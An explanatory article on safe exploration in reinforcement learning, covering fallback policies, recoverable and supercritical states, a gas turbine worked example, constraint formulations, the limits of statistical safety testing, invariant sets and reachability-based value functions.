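# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with fallback policies, in fixed and changing environments

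## Background: learning by trial when some errors cannot be undone

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and over many trials it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Nobody supplies the right answers in advance, so the program has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In a video game a bad try loses a few points, but on a gas turbine, a helicopter or a car it can wreck the machine or hurt somebody, and no later success makes up for that. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a program keep learning while preventing irreversible harm. One well-developed approach is to keep a trusted controller in reserve and let the program experiment only while that controller could still return the system to safety. Most of the theory behind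 this approach applies to environments that do not change, but few real environments stay the same.

### States, actions and rewards

At every step, the learner observes the *state* of its environment, which might be the height, speed and tilt of a model helicopter. It picks an *action*, such as increasing the throttle a little. The helicopter moves to a new state and the learner receives a reward. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

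Researchers usually model reinforcement learning problems as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function p(s′ | s, a) for the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a function r(s, a) for the reward. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Since an action can pay off long after the learner takes it, the immediate reward is a poor guide. A helicopter that climbs burns fuel now and gains room to manoeuvre later. The *value* of a state under a given policy takes the later rewards into account:

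V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps when the learner starts in s and follows the policy, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 percent as much as the same reward now.

Training usually comes in *episodes*. Each episode begins in a starting state and runs for a number of steps or until something goes wrong, and then a *reset* returns the system to the start. A good deal of theory depends on this reset. A simulator can put a crashed helicopter back on its pad within milliseconds, but a real helicopter that crashes has to be replaced.

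### Exploring, exploiting and regret

Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine through either of two corridors and earns more points for a quicker trip. The left corridor has averaged 5 points over a hundred trips. The robot has tried the right one twice and averaged 4. Going left again *exploits* what the robot has learned so far. But two trips are little evidence, and if the right corridor's true average is 6, a robot that always takes the corridor with the higher average so far may never discover this. If the robot goes right, it *explores*. It will probably earn a point less today, but it might earn a point more on every later trip. Whether that is worth it depends largely on how many trips remain.

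The simplest way to strike a balance is *epsilon-greedy* exploration. With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the action with the best estimate, and with probability ε, often 0.1 or 0.01, it picks at random from all the actions. The method is crude, but the learner keeps trying every action, so every estimate eventually becomes accurate.

*Optimistic* exploration is more selective. The learner adds a bonus for ignorance to each estimate and takes the action with the highest total. One common version of that total is

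Q(a) + c·√(ln t / N(a))

where Q(a) is the average reward from action a so far, N(a) is the number of times the learner has tried it, t is the number of steps so far and c sets the strength of the bonus. An action with few trials has a large bonus, and an action with none goes to the front of the queue. If it turns out badly, the bonus shrinks and the learner drops it. R-max, a well-known algorithm for Markov decision processes, works on the same principle, crediting every poorly known transition with the largest reward possible.

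Researchers compare such methods by their *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best fixed policy. If the right corridor is worth 6 points and the left one 5, every trip to the left adds one point of regret. A robot that always goes left has a regret of 1,000 after 1,000 trips. An epsilon-greedy robot with ε at 0.01 that has already found the better corridor still goes left about once in 200 trips, so its regret keeps growing by about 5 points per 1,000 trips. The regret of a *no-regret* algorithm grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Optimistic exploration achieves this on simple problems like this one.

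### When one error is permanent

Suppose the epsilon-greedy learner has ten actions at every step, and one of them destroys the machine. With ε at 0.01, the learner draws an action at random on 1 step in 100 on average, and 1 in 10 of those draws is the fatal action, so the risk is 1 in 1,000 per step. The chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and the chance of surviving 5,000 is below 1 percent. A controller that acts ten times a second takes its first 1,000 steps in under two minutes. This is the favourable case, in which the learner's estimates already rank the fatal action last and only the random draws, which don't depend on the estimates, can select it.

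Shrinking ε as the learner gains experience lowers the risk at each step, but the learner may still be certain to fail eventually. Suppose ε falls as 1/t, so that it is 0.01 at step 100 and 0.001 at step 1,000. The learner then has about a 47 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 25 percent chance of surviving a million, and the probability keeps falling towards zero. A faster schedule can leave some chance of surviving indefinitely, but only if the ε values add up to a finite total. In that case the learner makes only finitely many random tries, so some of its estimates may stay wrong permanently.

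An optimistic learner fares worse because it tries new actions first, so it takes the fatal one within its first ten steps. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that neither epsilon-greedy exploration nor R-max tries to avoid danger. They suspected that more sophisticated strategies, which follow one coherent plan over many steps, could do even more harm than random actions.

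Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that the proofs of good performance for these methods rely on *ergodicity*, an assumption that authors often present as a harmless technicality. Ergodicity means that from any state, some policy leads to any other state, so the learner can eventually recover from every mistake. They argued that most physical systems violate this assumption because they can break. A mistake can also be irreversible without causing any damage, as when a skier drops into a valley with no lift and cannot get back.

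Other assumptions, such as periodic resets, also remove the problem of irreversible errors. In bandit problems, where the learner chooses repeatedly among options in a single unchanging situation, limiting the size of rewards is enough, because it limits the harm from one bad choice. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) drops that limit, so the expected regret from a single action can become infinite. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that the definition of regret can also hide the problem, though less visibly. Some definitions compare the learner with a better policy only from the states the learner has actually reached. By that measure, a robot car that has just crashed performs perfectly from then on, because no policy could do better with a wrecked car.

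No guarantee is possible without some assumption of this kind. Plaut and colleagues show this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which the learner chooses between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good choice, because the only way to find out is to take one of the actions, which cannot be undone. A guarantee therefore requires prior knowledge, outside help, or an environment where errors can be undone.

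Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a learner that can consult a mentor. They proved that, in general, the learner must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both outcomes, asking less and less often over time, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting, where catastrophes cannot happen.

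### The fallback idea

A fallback policy is an especially usable form of prior knowledge. It is paired with a *task policy*, which learns to seek reward but is not trusted to be safe. The *fallback policy* may perform the task poorly, but there is good reason to trust it to bring the system back to safety. Before each action of the task policy takes effect, a check determines whether the fallback could still do so from the next state. If it could, that state is *recoverable* and the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback's action replaces it, which is called an *override*. Suppose a helicopter is diving at 20 metres per second and the fallback can slow the descent by 10 metres per second every second. It needs 20 metres to pull out. At a height of 100 metres the task policy can continue the dive, but the override must come while more than 20 metres remain. In *Safe Exploration via Policy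 Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use a cautious policy trained on old data or in a simulator as the fallback. It takes over when a pessimistic forecast of the coming harm would exceed a fixed safety budget. They prove that, with high probability, the system stays within the budget in every episode, and they give an upper bound on its regret.

That proof, like nearly all the standard guarantees, assumes that the environment stays the same. The method of Wendl and colleagues relies on this assumption when it updates its set of possible models of the world. After each episode, it keeps only the models that fit every episode so far, so the set can shrink but never grow. A model that the data excluded in episode 3 is still excluded in episode 300, which is sound only if the same laws of motion held throughout.

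### Environments that change

An environment is *non-stationary* when its rewards, its dynamics or its safety limits change over time. Driving supplies an example of each.

- **Rewards.** A taxi driver's best waiting place is outside the station until the last train moves to an earlier hour. The roads and the car are the same as before, but the old habit earns less.
- **Dynamics.** The road freezes overnight. The same pressure on the same pedal now has a different result.
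- **Safety limits.** The speed limit outside a school drops when lessons end. The car handles as it did an hour ago, and a speed that was acceptable then is not acceptable now.

These changes can also happen at the same time. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) models the general case as a Markov decision process in which the transition probabilities, the rewards, the costs that measure harm and the limits on those costs can all vary with the current conditions. It studies abrupt changes and assumes that the learner is told about each one. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) keeps conditions fixed within an episode and lets them differ between episodes. Neither description fits slow wear very well, because wear changes conditions slightly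 at every step.

Safe reinforcement learning methods generally assume a fixed environment, as Coursey and colleagues note in their review of the field. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the assumed environment as stationary or slowly varying. Tomashevskiy writes that most methods also assume the safety limits are known in advance, and that fixed limits become either unsafe or needlessly strict when conditions change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) lists several extensions of safe reinforcement learning to changing dynamics, rewards or constraints.

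Survival is harder in a changing world because the learner has to keep exploring for as long as it runs, and any fixed risk per step, however small, will eventually lead to an error that cannot be undone. In a fixed world, the learner can stop experimenting once its estimates are good, which ends its exposure to danger. But if the world changes, a robot that has stopped using the right-hand corridor will never notice that builders have cleared it. Old data also slow the learner's adjustment. Suppose a corridor has averaged 5 points over 1,000 trips and its true value drops to 3. A plain average over all trips needs another 1,000 trips to fall to 4. The measure of success also has to change, to *dynamic regret*, which compares the learner with the policy that is best at each moment.

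A change in the environment can also make the fallback fail. Suppose a car's fallback is to brake hard. From 50 kilometres an hour, it stops in about 14 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.7, which is typical of dry asphalt. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs about 98 metres. If the safety check still uses the figure for dry asphalt, it will approve actions after which the car can no longer brake in time, and the error will not show until the car brakes.

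### How the problem took shape

Control engineers worked on safety long before reinforcement learning researchers did. According to *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), they mostly took safety to mean stability or keeping a system within set constraints. To handle change, they had developed adaptive control, in which the controller retunes its own parameters as the system drifts, though its classical forms need a known model structure. They had also built the Simplex architecture, which backs up a complex controller with a simple trusted one. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues formulated the safety problem for reinforcement learning, including a backup policy, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), while looking for a way to train controllers on gas turbines.

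Eight years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents and described it as arguably the most studied of them. The paper starts from what engineers already did, such as programming a helicopter to override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They probably cannot list in advance every failure that a program running a power grid could cause, so the paper calls for a more principled approach. Two of the approaches it sketches are fallback ideas. One lets the learner run freely inside a region where even the worst action is survivable, and the other limits it to actions from which a trusted policy could recover. The paper treats robustness to changed conditions as a separate problem, in its own section.

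In 2026 the two problems are hard to separate because more learning is meant to happen outside the simulator. Wendl and colleagues tested their method on physical hardware. Coursey and colleagues use a Mars rover as their motivating example. It has to keep adapting to new terrain, weather and wear on its own parts, and one bad experiment could end its mission.

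## Stating what counts as safe

To check that a fallback policy keeps a system safe, we first need to define what it must prevent. The definition must cover forbidden events and the states from which those events can no longer be avoided. For example, a car heading for a wall two metres away at 100 kilometres an hour has not crashed yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. When harm can't be ruled out completely, the definition must also specify how much risk is acceptable.

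### Fatal, supercritical, critical and safe

Hans and colleagues start from the reward. They call a transition from one state to the next *fatal* if its reward is below a threshold τ, which marks the point where damage begins. They then sort states by what can still happen from them:

- A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens.
- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical, but at least one available action is fatal or could lead to a supercritical state.
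- A state is *safe* if it is neither critical nor supercritical.

For the car, the crash is the fatal transition. A state is supercritical if the car is already too close to stop in time. It is critical if the driver can still stop in time but could not after accelerating for another moment. It is safe if the driver could accelerate for another moment and still have room to brake.

A safe policy, in their terms, leads from every critical state back to a safe one in a finite number of steps, without a fatal transition. In safe states, it takes only actions that keep the system in safe states. A problem is *safely explorable* if such a policy exists and exploration begins in a safe state.

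"Supercritical" is defined over all possible policies, whereas "recoverable" depends on the particular fallback. A poor fallback may fail in a state that another policy could survive, so the learner has to stay in states from which its own fallback can recover.

### A gas turbine worked by hand

The definitions are easiest to see in BurnSim, the small gas turbine simulation on which Hans and colleagues tested their method. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. The state consists of the fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and the humming h. At each step the controller lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.95. If f′ and h′ are the values after the action, then

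h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

and a transition is fatal if r is below −1. The first term of the reward pays for power and the second subtracts a penalty for humming. Each step multiplies the humming by 2f′, until it reaches a floor of f′/5, so humming grows when the fuel is above 0.5 and shrinks when it is below.

At a fuel level of 0.9, the reward is 3.24 if the humming is 0.5, 3.21 if it is 1 and 2.92 if it is 3. By current reward, these three states are almost equally good. Suppose the controller now cuts the fuel at every step. Each cell gives the humming and then the reward.

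| Step | Fuel | Start at 0.5 | Start at 1 | Start at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50; 3.24 | 1.00; 3.21 | 3.00; 2.92 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85; 2.87 | 1.70; 2.80 | 5.10; 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.36; 2.50 | 2.72; 2.30 | 8.16; 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.04; 2.11 | 4.08; 1.63 | 12.24; **−3.60** |
| 4 | 0.70 | 2.86; 1.66 | 5.71; 0.72 | |
| 5 | 0.65 | 3.71; 1.18 | 7.43; −0.44 | |
| 6 | 0.60 | 4.46; 0.69 | 8.91; **−1.65** | |
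| 7 | 0.55 | 4.90; 0.29 | | |
| 8 | 0.50 | 4.90; 0.08 | | |
| 9 | 0.45 | 4.41; 0.06 | | |
| 10 | 0.40 | 3.53; 0.16 | | |

If the humming starts at 0.5, the turbine recovers, and the reward falls no lower than 0.06. If it starts at 1, the turbine passes the fatal limit at the sixth step, and if it starts at 3, at the third. No other policy would help in those two cases, because the humming keeps growing until the fuel is down to 0.5, and the fuel has to pass through every level on the way. By the time the fuel reaches 0.6, the humming is at least 8.9 times its starting value, and at that fuel level any humming above 7.93 is fatal.

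The same arithmetic gives the borders at a fuel level of 0.9. The state is safe when the humming is between 0.18, the floor at this fuel level, and about 0.21. It is critical between about 0.21 and 0.73, and supercritical above that. A humming of 0.5 is therefore critical. If the controller keeps the fuel at 0.9 for a single step, the humming rises to 0.9 and the turbine is lost. A fallback can prevent this only if it cuts the fuel at once.

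The learner in the paper was not given these equations. It used its own data to estimate the lowest reward it would receive if it took a given action and then switched to the fallback policy, and it tried the action only if that estimate was acceptable. It tried everything it judged safe near its starting state before going further.

Hans and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, the fallback was a ready-made rule that raised the fuel at levels up to 0.4 and cut it above that. In the other, the learner first derived a fallback from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher. Exploration caused no fatal transitions in either experiment, and it covered a large part of the region that was safe to explore. The region was smaller with the learned fallback. Hans and colleagues attribute this to the short teacher recording, which led to a weaker fallback, so the learner rejected actions sooner than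 necessary. The two experiments also used different methods of finding the way back to unexplored states, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fallback.

The data from both experiments were good enough for Neural Fitted Q-Iteration to match the best possible policy's average reward of 1.166. Dynamic programming reached 1.164 with the ready-made fallback and 1.132 with the learned one. The turbine can briefly earn a reward of about 3 at high fuel, far more than it can sustain. BurnSim has only two variables and no randomness, and the paper left high-dimensional problems, stochastic problems and errors in the safety estimate for later work.

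### Choosing how much risk to accept

Hans and colleagues define an action as supercritical if it has any probability above zero of leading to a supercritical state. This definition works for a deterministic turbine, but not under the bell-curve noise that Wendl and colleagues assume in their proofs, as do Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Such noise has no upper limit, so a large enough jolt could move the system from any state into any region. In a problem with a forbidden region, every state is therefore supercritical, and the problem is not safely explorable.

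Designers therefore often settle for a weaker requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven versions in use. The choice is mostly among the first three rows below, and the fourth comes from work on baselines. C is the total cost of a run, R its total reward and R₀ the total reward of a known baseline policy. The last column applies each requirement to a policy that does no harm in 99 runs out of 100 and causes a cost of 100 in the remaining one.

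| Requirement | In symbols | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| No violation ever | P(violation during the run) = 0 | Fails |
| Violations are rare | P(violation during the run) ≤ ε | Passes if ε is at least 0.01 |
| Average cost within a budget | E[C] ≤ d | Passes if d is at least 1 |
| Reward close to a baseline | E[R] ≥ (1 − α)·E[R₀] | Depends only on its reward |

**A limit on the probability of a violation.** *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to stay inside a set of acceptable states throughout a run with probability at least 1 − δ. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the same kind of limit for rules about sequences of events as well as single states. The limit covers the whole run because small risks per step add up, as they did for the epsilon-greedy learner. To keep the total risk below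 1 percent over 1,000 steps, a designer can allow each step a risk of 1 in 100,000, or divide the total unevenly over the steps, as *RECREG* does.

A requirement of this kind ignores severity, so a scratched bumper counts as much as a wrecked car. It also doesn't limit the number of runs. Each episode during learning is another run, so with ε at 0.01, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent episodes can be as high as 63 percent.

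**A budget for average cost.** The most common formulation adds two things to a Markov decision process: a cost c(s, a), which puts a number on the harm at each step, and a budget d. The result is a *constrained Markov decision process*, and the learner's task is to

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

It is popular partly because cost has the same mathematical form as reward. A learner can therefore subtract λ times the cost from the reward and run an ordinary algorithm, raising λ whenever the average cost exceeds the budget.

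Relying on the average is a weakness because a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many harmless runs, as *SteinGate* (2026) points out. The policy in the table does this, with an average cost of 1 and a disaster in one run in a hundred. Raising λ does not help, because the algorithm cannot distinguish between two policies with the same average cost.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained policies with five standard algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot problems, with a safety budget of 25 per episode. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest episode totals, a measure known as *conditional value at risk*. These averages were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies were also over budget on average, so an ordinary evaluation would have caught them. But one algorithm,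 CPO, met the budget on one task with an average of 19, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

A designer can instead limit the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. This is stricter, but a policy with a cost of 200 in one run out of 100 and zero in the rest would still meet a budget of 25, because its ten worst runs average 20. The stricter limit may also be unattainable. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraint in four ways on one navigation task, the policies stopped earning reward, and the cost of their worst episodes was still more than five times the budget. On simulated running robots with a speed limit, several methods met the stricter limit and kept a high reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often an episode can be both safe and successful, but they have only a correlation so far, because the successes were all on running tasks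 and the failures all on navigation tasks.

A total cost also doesn't show how bad any single step was. If the cost is the number of kilometres per hour above the speed limit, then a run with 100 steps at 1 over has the same total cost as a run with one step at 100 over. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost along a run instead of the sum, which is closer to the instruction never to enter an unsafe region. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the budget but also checks each action against a limit that depends on the remaining budget and time. Tracking the remaining budget is useful because, as Wachi and colleagues prove, a run stays within its total budget exactly when the cost at every step is no more than what remains at that step.

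Many formulations also discount later costs as they do later rewards, which is hard to justify when the harm is permanent. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 100 for wrecking the machine at step 500 counts as only 0.66, so a policy that is certain to wreck it at that step would meet a budget of 1.

Wendl and colleagues guarantee safety in this discounted, average sense. They prove that the policy in use has an expected cost within the budget in every episode, but the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the budget. Their phrase "with high probability" refers to the chance that the learner's set of possible models contains the true one.

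**Turning a budget into a probability.** With a suitable choice of cost, a budget on expected cost also limits the probability of a violation. Suppose every step in a forbidden state has a cost of 1, all other steps have a cost of 0, and there is no discounting. The expected cost is then the expected number of steps in forbidden states, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one such step. A budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most 0.01. The reverse does not hold, so the budget can be much too strict. A policy that enters a forbidden region in one run out of 1,000 and stays there for 50 steps has a violation probability of 0.001, but its expected cost is 0.05, which exceeds the budget. If the run ends at the first violation, the expected cost equals the violation probability, so the two requirements are the same.

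**A minimum reward.** The baseline requirement needs no separate measure of harm. A company that already runs a working controller may only require the new one to earn, say, at least 90 percent as much while it learns. A later section covers algorithms for this. But a policy can meet the requirement and still be unsafe. Suppose the baseline earns 100 per run, and a new policy earns 120 in 19 runs out of 20 and wrecks the machine in the twentieth, earning nothing. It averages 114 and passes, unless the reward includes a realistic cost for the machine. And if the baseline itself is dangerous, matching its reward does little to show that the new policy is safe.

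The designer must also decide when the requirement has to hold. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that are safe only once learning has finished from those that are safe throughout. Of the online algorithms they list for average budgets, only DOPE guarantees safety during training. Most of those they list for the strictest kind of limit, which applies at every step with certainty, also do so. Safe exploration needs a guarantee during training. Wendl and colleagues require it for every episode, as do Vignola and colleagues.

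Meeting that demand again requires the two conditions of Hans and colleagues, in a different form. Vignola and colleagues assume that the learner starts with a rough model of the system and a limit on the model's error. They also assume that at least one policy stays below the budget by some margin in every version of the system consistent with that model and limit.

### What testing can establish

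Suppose the designer settles on a violation probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per run. The most direct way to check a policy is to run it many times and count. If the true probability is p, then n independent runs pass without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs n to be large enough that a policy at exactly that rate would get through with probability 0.05 or less:

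0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

That is about 30,000 runs without a violation. Doctors know a shortcut for the same calculation. After n operations without a given complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*).

Even a good policy can fail the test. A policy whose true violation rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, has about a 26 percent chance of at least one violation in 30,000 runs. If one violation occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total to reach the same conclusion.

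In a simulator, 30,000 runs may take an afternoon. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 episodes for each policy under each set of conditions. One policy, for a simulated four-legged robot, never exceeded its safety budget, but the upper bound on its violation rate was still 0.0004 after a correction for testing several conditions at once. Training under a probability limit takes even more data, because the learner must re-estimate the probability after each update. According to a formula from Mestres and colleagues, estimating it to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence takes roughly 88,000 runs per update, and more for policies with many parameters. They trained their policies in simulation before moving them to a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

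On real machines, the amount of testing needed soon becomes impractical. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) puts the fatal accident rate of human drivers at no more than about 1 in 250 million kilometres. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is at least that safe would take 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 kilometres an hour would need 17 years to cover that distance. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, likewise concludes that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability needed in software on which lives depend.

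The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. GS and colleagues ensured this by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every episode. Thirty thousand runs on one robot in one warehouse share the same floor, temperature and slowly wearing joints, so they contain much less information than thirty thousand independent runs would.

Most importantly, the result applies only to the conditions of the test. GS and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if the robot missed its task or went over its safety budget. One navigation policy failed in 2.9 percent of episodes under normal conditions. The rate stayed at about 3 percent with noise in the actuators, but rose to 68 percent with noise of similar strength in the sensors. Ten thousand episodes gave a very precise estimate of the failure rate under normal conditions, but that estimate could not be used to predict the rate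 with sensor noise.

The bound also applies only to one fixed policy. GS and colleagues stopped all learning before they began to count. If a task policy changes after every episode, a clean record for an earlier version does not limit the risk of the current one. If the fallback stays the same while the task policy learns, evidence about the fallback can accumulate for as long as conditions stay the same.

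## Choosing and checking a fallback policy

Even a very poor task policy does no harm if the fallback can rescue the system from every state it reaches. The designer therefore has to find a reliable fallback and determine which states it can rescue the system from. Candidates range from controllers that have run a plant for years to neural networks that learn alongside the task policy.

### The controller already in place

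Many plants already have a basic controller, and Hans and colleagues suggest using it as the fallback, provided it acts safely. It costs nothing extra, and the operators know how it behaves.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a program that Google has used to cool data centres. The program adjusts the cooling equipment every five minutes to save energy. If it violates a safety constraint, the system switches automatically to a neutral state, and operators can return control to the site's conventional rules at any time. Google also confined the program to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability. Even so, cooling efficiency improved by 12 percent at launch and by about 30 percent after nine months.

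*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of a related program, BCOOLER, tried on several university buildings and a commercial building. The conventional controller runs the plant by default, and BCOOLER takes over only after the operator flips a switch. The conventional controller resumes automatically if BCOOLER exceeds a limit by more than a tolerated amount or finds no permitted action. Staff can also switch BCOOLER off manually, and it then stays off until somebody flips the switch again. In three-month trials, BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

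In this arrangement, control can return after a violation has happened. That is acceptable in a building, which warms slowly, and Luo and colleagues write that small violations were tolerable. It would be too late for a car heading towards a wall.

The trials also showed that a controller can run a plant well for years without meeting a formal safety requirement. The team and the building managers wrote down 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings, which nobody had needed to state so exactly before. Some limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. A good operating record is also limited evidence because it covers only the states that arose while the controller was in charge. An exploring learner may hand over the plant in a state that the controller has never encountered.

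Sometimes the evidence for a conventional controller is purely statistical. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) assumes a fallback that reaches a goal region with probability at least 1 − ε from any starting state. The fallback could be a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which corrects for the present error, its running total and its rate of change. The switching rule lets the task policy act only a finite number of times, so the fallback eventually has sole control and the combination also reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee does not rule out harm on the way. Under stronger assumptions, a second theorem limits how far the system can stray from the goal, but this rules out a collision only if every obstacle lies beyond that distance.

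### A set the system never leaves

A stronger guarantee requires an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. If the set contains no forbidden state, a fallback that takes over in any of its states can keep the system safe indefinitely.

Consider a system with one state variable x, which should stay near 0:

x′ = 1.2x + u + w

Without control, x grows by 20 percent at every step. The controller chooses u between −1 and 1, and an unpredictable disturbance adds w, between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the fallback follows the rule u = −0.25x. Then

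x′ = 0.95x + w

If x is between −4 and 4, the next value is at most 0.95 × 4 + 0.2 = 4 in size. The rule's action is at most 0.25 × 4 = 1 in size, which is within the limit. The interval from −4 to 4 is therefore invariant.

No other rule can do better. Suppose x is 4 + d, with d above zero. The strongest correction is u = −1, which gives

x′ = 1.2(4 + d) − 1 + w = 3.8 + 1.2d + w

If w is 0.2, x′ is 4 + 1.2d, so the excess grows by 20 percent. The same can happen at every later step, so no permitted action can guarantee a return. The system may still return by chance. From 4.5, it moves to 4.4 with no disturbance but to 4.6 with the worst one.

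*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) calls a set *forward* invariant if a given policy keeps the system inside it, and *control* invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the system inside. The interval is both, and it is also *robustly* invariant because the result holds for every disturbance within the bound.

Invariance alone does not make a good fallback. If w stays at 0.2, the rule u = −0.25x lets x drift from 0 towards 4, where the task policy has almost no room to act. The stronger rule u = −0.5x, cut off at −1 and 1, keeps the same interval invariant and also pulls the system inwards. From x = 3, it brings x below 1 within eight steps, even under the worst disturbance.

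With more variables, the whole invariant set is usually hard to find, but a small one around a resting point can often be found. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how to extend it. The computer simulates the fallback from the current state for a fixed number of steps and counts the state as recoverable if the simulated run stays within the limits and ends in the small set.

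Suppose the designer has proved only that the stronger rule keeps x between −1 and 1 once it is there. The designer can then certify x = 3 by simulating eight steps against the worst disturbance, but x = 3.9 needs 21 steps. Longer simulations allow the designer to certify more states, but they take more computing, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that long forecasts are more sensitive to noise.

The fallback also limits the region. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), simple linear rules are easy to certify but typically recover only a small part of the states that a better policy could. Much recent work therefore tries to learn the fallback.

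### Learning to avoid the worst moment

An ordinary reinforcement learner would make a poor fallback because it maximises total reward. Suppose one course of action gives rewards of 3, 3, −5 and 4, and another gives 1, 0, 1 and 0. The totals are 5 and 2, so an ordinary learner chooses the first, even if −5 means a damaged turbine. Hans and colleagues instead train the fallback to maximise the lowest reward still to come, which is −5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

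To do so, they alter the Bellman equation, which in its ordinary form defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action afterwards. Their version is

Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The inner minimum is the lower of the next reward and the worst reward after that, given the best later actions. The outer minimum is taken over every possible next state s′, so the result is for the worst outcome.

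This equation has a drawback. If every reward is above −1,000, setting Q to −1,000 everywhere also satisfies it, so a learner with estimates that are much too low may never correct them. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes a discounted version that has exactly one solution. For a fixed policy, with m(s) as the safety margin in state s and negative margins as violations, it becomes

V(s) = (1 − γ)·m(s) + γ·min[ m(s), V(s′) ]

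As γ approaches 1, V approaches the lowest margin still to come. For smaller γ, the discount can change what the value means, a problem that *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) raises about some earlier methods. Suppose the margin is 10 at every step until an unavoidable crash, where it is −1. With γ at 0.99, V is −0.89 one step before the crash but slightly positive ten steps before it. A check that accepts every positive value would let the learner into a state where the crash is certain. With γ at 0.999, this error first appears 96 steps before the crash. The 2026 paper proposes a discounted equation that preserves the border between safe and unsafe states.

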